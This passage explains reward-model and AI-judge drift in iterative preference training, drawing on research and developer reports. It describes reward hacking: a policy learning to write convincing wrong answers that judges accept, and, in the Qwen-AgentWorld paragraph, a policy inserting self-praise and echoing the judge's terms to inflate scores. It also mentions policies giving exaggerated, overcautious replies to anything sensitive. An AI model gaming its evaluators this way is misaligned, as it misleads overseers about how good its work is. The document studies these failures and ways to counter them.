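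To control length, the researchers preferred the shortest response with a score close to the best and rejected the longest of the low-scoring responses. If a prompt's scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 40% of that range, the preferred response is the shortest that scores at least 4.2, and the rejected response is the longest that scores at most 3.8. Without this rule, answers in the fourth round averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

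Fresh pairs can also lose their contrast as a policy improves. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that a self-rewarding model's newer answers all tend to score highly, which leaves little difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Taking the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model restored the contrast, because those answers were worse, and substantially improved results.

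### When a newer judge is worse than an older one

A current judge can also make errors that don't show up in its own scores. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left no room for reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

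Going back to the old judge wouldn't have solved the problem. A frozen copy of the starting model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The policy had learned to write more convincing mistakes, and judges that took no part in the training also accepted more of them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
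| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

*How often other judges accepted the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, from Zhou.*

Changing the judging procedure helped. When the model had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. This approach suits questions with one correct answer, but it's hard to see how a judge could use it to grade an essay.

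The damage also depends on how often the policy is wrong. The share of answers accepted can exceed the share that are correct by at most the share that are wrong, so the gap could reach 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy but only 10 points for one with 90%. When the policy could reason step by step, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Zhou therefore shows the damage that can occur on tasks a model usually gets wrong, rather than in typical preference training.

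Updating the judge alongside the policy carries a similar risk if the updates bring in no outside information. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that scores the current policy's answers, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as good and bad examples. This adapts the reward model to new text, but any answer it confidently overrates becomes a good example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so it can adjust as the policy changes with little extra overhead. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that a judge and a policy that adapt too closely to each other can settle on shared shortcuts unless something outside the loop corrects them.

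A judge doesn't always go out of date in repeated training. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge trained alongside the policy, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. It improved most on chat and on hard comparisons, and got slightly worse on easy ones. A benchmark can show that a judge has kept its general ability, but not whether the latest policy exploits a weakness that the benchmark doesn't cover.

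A newer judge can also be worse simply because it learned from fewer comparisons, like the reward models that Wolf and colleagues trained only on the newest data, or because it is a less capable model, like the smallest AI judge in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Before rescoring a dataset, a developer could have people compare the responses in a sample of old pairs and a sample of new pairs, then see which judge agrees with them more often on each sample.

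### What developers have reported

In an early detailed account from 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between very good answers. To fill this gap, they added comparisons between responses from their best policies during weekly retraining. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected responses from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

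Even after retraining on all the data, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers less often on newer responses. It matched their choices on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those from an intermediate batch, and 67% of those from the newest policies. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. This helps explain why improvements get smaller from round to round, even with fresh responses and human judges.

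The same report describes a problem that more data of the same kind would not have solved. At one stage, many policies gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* of two responses so that conversations would expose the model's weaknesses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Anthropic reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

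Anthropic backed its practice with a controlled experiment, whereas the published accounts of Meta's schedules only describe what the company did. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Llama 2 went through roughly weekly rounds in which crowdworkers compared responses from the newest models. Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in the mixture throughout. It evidently considered old comparisons from other models worth keeping for its reward models, but the accounts don't show how much they contributed. *RLHF Workflow* notes that neither Anthropic nor Meta fully disclosed its data and training details, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

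For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with repeated rounds of rejection sampling (keeping the best of several responses), SFT and DPO, as Ackermann and colleagues describe. In each round, a reward model labelled new samples from the model being trained. This brings a reward model back into DPO as the judge, and that judge could go out of date.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a more recent report from the Qwen team, describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, with a language model as one of the judges. The policy learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as saying that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check, which self-praise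 can't influence. Such a check doesn't become less accurate as the policy's style changes, but it covers only the parts of a response that a rule can verify.
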